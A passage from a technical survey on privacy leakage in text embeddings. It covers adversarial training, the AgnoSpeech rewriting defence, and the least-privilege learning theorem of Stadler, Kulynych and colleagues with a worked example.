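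The success on the last token was also modest and fragile. There were only three points of leakage to remove, and recovery rose again to 22.7% when training continued from step 1,200 to step 2,000 with the same settings. The strongest adversary that Liu and colleagues tried left recovery at 22.8% and halved the summaries' overlap with the clinicians' own text. The differences between these runs are not much larger than the margin of error, but there is no sign that more adversarial pressure improves privacy. Liu and colleagues chose their best version on separate validation data, which is a sensible precaution when results fluctuate like this.

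They also trained an adversary on the averaged vector, this time using a two-layer network. The lowest recovery on validation data was 30.8%, perhaps because clues spread over many tokens are harder to suppress. Telling the model to be neutral about demographics made almost no difference to the last-token vector either. An MLP scored 23.3% with the instruction and 23.6% without it.

Song and Shmatikov had also found that when they used adversarial training on one layer of a face classifier, an attacker could still convert the network into an identity detector by starting from another layer.

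### Rewriting the text first

Anything removed from the text before encoding is missing from every vector an observer could obtain, whether from a single layer or an average. In 2026, Meisenbacher and colleagues developed AgnoSpeech, which removes text in this way for hate speech detection. The first stage deletes names and other direct identifiers. The second scores each remaining word by how much it helps to detect hate speech and keeps the top 60%. An optional third stage puts some of the deleted words back at random to make the text more readable.

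They trained new detectors on the rewritten texts and probed them for authorship. The table gives the detector's F1 and then the probe's accuracy, both as percentages, for the faster of two versions of the method.

| Text | Reddit, 25 authors | Reddit, 50 authors | Twitter, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0 / 39.8 | 86.0 / 21.7 | 91.0 / 88.2 |
| Identifiers deleted | 90.2 / 38.7 | 86.6 / 19.7 | 88.7 / 84.5 |
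| Less useful words also deleted | 89.6 / 16.7 | 87.4 / 10.5 | 78.7 / 70.3 |
| Some words restored | 88.7 / 26.0 | 88.4 / 12.6 | 86.1 / 75.1 |
| Majority baseline for authorship | 8.2 | 4.5 | 53.1 |

Deleting identifiers had little effect, as one would expect if the probe recognised people by their style and subjects. Deleting the less useful words cut the probe's margin over the baseline by almost three quarters for the 25 Reddit authors, and the detector worked as well as before. This is one of the best results for any defence on text, and the method did not require a list of private attributes.

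This result may be partly due to the data. The Reddit labels came from a keyword analysis, so a detector might need only a few words from each comment. On Twitter, where authorship was closely related to the label, the same stage lowered the detector's score by 12.3 points. Always answering "not hateful" would score about 70% there, so the detector lost more than half of its advantage over that baseline. The slower version of the method lowered the score by 7.1 points, and authorship could still be recovered 72.9% of the time.

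The rewritten comments are also hard to read, so a human moderator would struggle to review them. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a text, rose from 377 to 3,603 for the 25 Reddit authors. Still, AgnoSpeech kept far more of the useful signal than the strictest alternatives. One method based on differential privacy reduced the probe's accuracy to 4.8%, below the baseline, but the resulting detector scored 70.0%, barely better than calling every comment harmless.

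### The label's own leakage and the least-privilege principle

If a service is supposed to receive the label, no defence can hide from it what the label itself reveals. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues call this fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024). For a private attribute $s$, it is the accuracy of the best guess $\hat{s}$ from the label $y$ alone, $\Pr[s = \hat{s}(y)]$, which was 80% in the earlier example of reviews by men and women. Users may not expect a label to reveal anything else about them. In a collection of face photographs that Stadler and colleagues studied, the label "attractive" made it easier to guess whether the person was male.

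The best a vector could do is reveal the label and nothing more. This resembles the principle of least privilege in computer security, which says that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Stadler and colleagues turned the principle into a definition. A vector satisfies it with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $s$,

$$\frac{\Pr[s = \hat{s}(h, y)]}{\Pr[s = \hat{s}(y)]} \leq 2^{\gamma}.$$

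The numerator is the accuracy of an ideal observer who has both the vector and the label, and the denominator is the fundamental leakage. If $\gamma = 0$, the vector gives the observer no advantage over having the label alone, and if $\gamma = 1$, it can at most double the observer's success rate. The attribute can be any fact, including a random one, that depends on the text, the label or both.

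They measure the vector's usefulness in the same units:

$$I_\infty(y; h) = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[y = \hat{y}(h)]}{\Pr[y = \hat{y}]},$$

where the denominator is the majority baseline for the label. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible texts and labels, and that every text could have any label: $P(y \mid x) > 0$ for all $x$ and $y$. This second condition, strict positivity, is plausible when people disagree about labels or make mistakes. Under these assumptions, no encoder can satisfy the principle with parameter $\gamma$ and have a usefulness greater than $\gamma$. The same holds if ordinary mutual information measures usefulness.

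The proof uses a formula for the worst case over all attributes, called conditional maximal leakage:

$$\mathcal{L}(x \to h \mid y) = \log_2 \max_y \sum_h \;\max_{x:\,P(x \mid y) > 0} P(h \mid x).$$

Strict positivity means that every text is possible under every label. The innermost maximum therefore runs over all texts, and knowing the label does not reduce the leakage. Everything $h$ reveals about $y$ comes from $x$, so the leakage about $x$ is at least as large as the usefulness of $h$ for predicting $y$.

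### A worked example of the theorem

Let the text $x$ be a single fair bit, let the label $y$ equal $x$ with probability 0.9, and let the vector be $h = x$. The vector then contains only the prediction of a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

An observer guesses the label correctly half of the time without the vector and 90% of the time with it, so the vector's usefulness is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bit. The obvious private attribute is $x$ itself. Someone who knows only the label guesses $x$ correctly 90% of the time, and someone who also has the vector is always right. The gain is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bit, well below the 0.85 bit that some attribute must reach under the theorem.

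The formula for conditional maximal leakage gives 1 bit, which is much larger than 0.15. Both values of $x$ are possible for either value of $y$. For $h = 0$, the largest $P(h \mid x)$ is 1, when $x = 0$, and for $h = 1$ it is also 1, when $x = 1$. The sum is 2, and $\log_2 2 = 1$. This agrees with the theorem, since 1 is greater than 0.85.

The attribute that leaks a full bit is a strange one. Let $s$ be 10 whenever $x$ and $y$ disagree, and a random whole number from 1 to 9 whenever they agree. For someone who knows only $y$, all ten values are equally likely, and the best guess is right 10% of the time. Someone who also has the vector can tell whether $x$ and $y$ disagree. If they do, which happens 10% of the time, the observer is certain of $s$. If they agree, the observer has one chance in nine. The success rate is

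$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2,$$

twice as high as before.

No attribute that depends on $x$ alone can do this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the attribute's most likely value when $x$ is 0 and when $x$ is 1. The observer guesses the attribute correctly $(a+b)/2$ of the time with the vector, and at least $0.9\,(a+b)/2$ of the time with only the label, by assuming $x = y$. The gain is therefore at most $\log_2(1/0.9)$, the same 0.15 bit as for $x$ itself.

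The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may not be gender, age or anything else a user cares about. Even a one-bit verdict is a violation under the theorem, so it can't be used to tell a careful design from a careless one. A spam filter that runs entirely on the user's phone and sends only its verdict may be far more private than one that sends 128 numbers, but the theorem applies to both.

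### When the text fixes the label

The theorem does not apply if the text determines the label. The encoder can then compute the label exactly and send only that, which adds nothing for an observer who already has the label. In the example, let $y$ always equal $x$. If $y = 0$, the only possible text is $x = 0$, so the sum in the formula is 1 and the leakage is $\log_2 1 = 0$, although the vector still gives the label exactly.

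This change is abrupt. If $y$ equals $x$ with probability 0.999, the maximal leakage is still a full bit, although the vector improves the guess about $x$ by only 0.0014 bit. The maximal leakage stays this high because it depends on the texts with unexpected labels, however rare they are.

Some text labels come close to the exception. An automatic method assigned Coavoux and colleagues' blog topics using the words of the posts, so the text largely determined the label. An encoder that leaks only the topic then exists, but training still has to find it, and their classifier got the topic right only 58.3% of the time. Sentiment and hate speech labels usually depend on human judgement, so strict positivity is more realistic for them.

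### Hiding one attribute at a time

The experiments by Stadler and colleagues are more informative than the theorem about which real attributes leak. They used photographs labelled with 12 attributes, such as smiling, heavy makeup and pale skin. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then measured how well an observer could infer each of the others from the network's last hidden layer. Whichever attribute the network was trained to predict, the observer's gain on at least one other attribute was greater than the layer's usefulness for predicting the chosen one.

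They then used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but each time they found another whose leakage exceeded the vector's usefulness, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They got similar results on two tables of personal and hospital records, but did not test text.

Private information can exceed usefulness just because usefulness is small. If 90% of photographs have the same label, even a perfect classifier has a usefulness of only $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bit, and information about an evenly divided attribute can easily exceed that. But these were ordinary attributes that people might want to hide, unlike the random number in the worked example.

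Melis and colleagues suggested that least-privilege learning might protect users with less loss of usefulness than differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues prove that, under strict positivity, it cannot do this when protecting every attribute at once. In local differential privacy, the user's device adds enough randomness that changing the text can multiply the probability of any vector by at most $2^{\varepsilon}$. Any vector produced this way also satisfies the least-privilege principle with $\gamma = \varepsilon$, so both guarantees limit the vector's usefulness in the same way.
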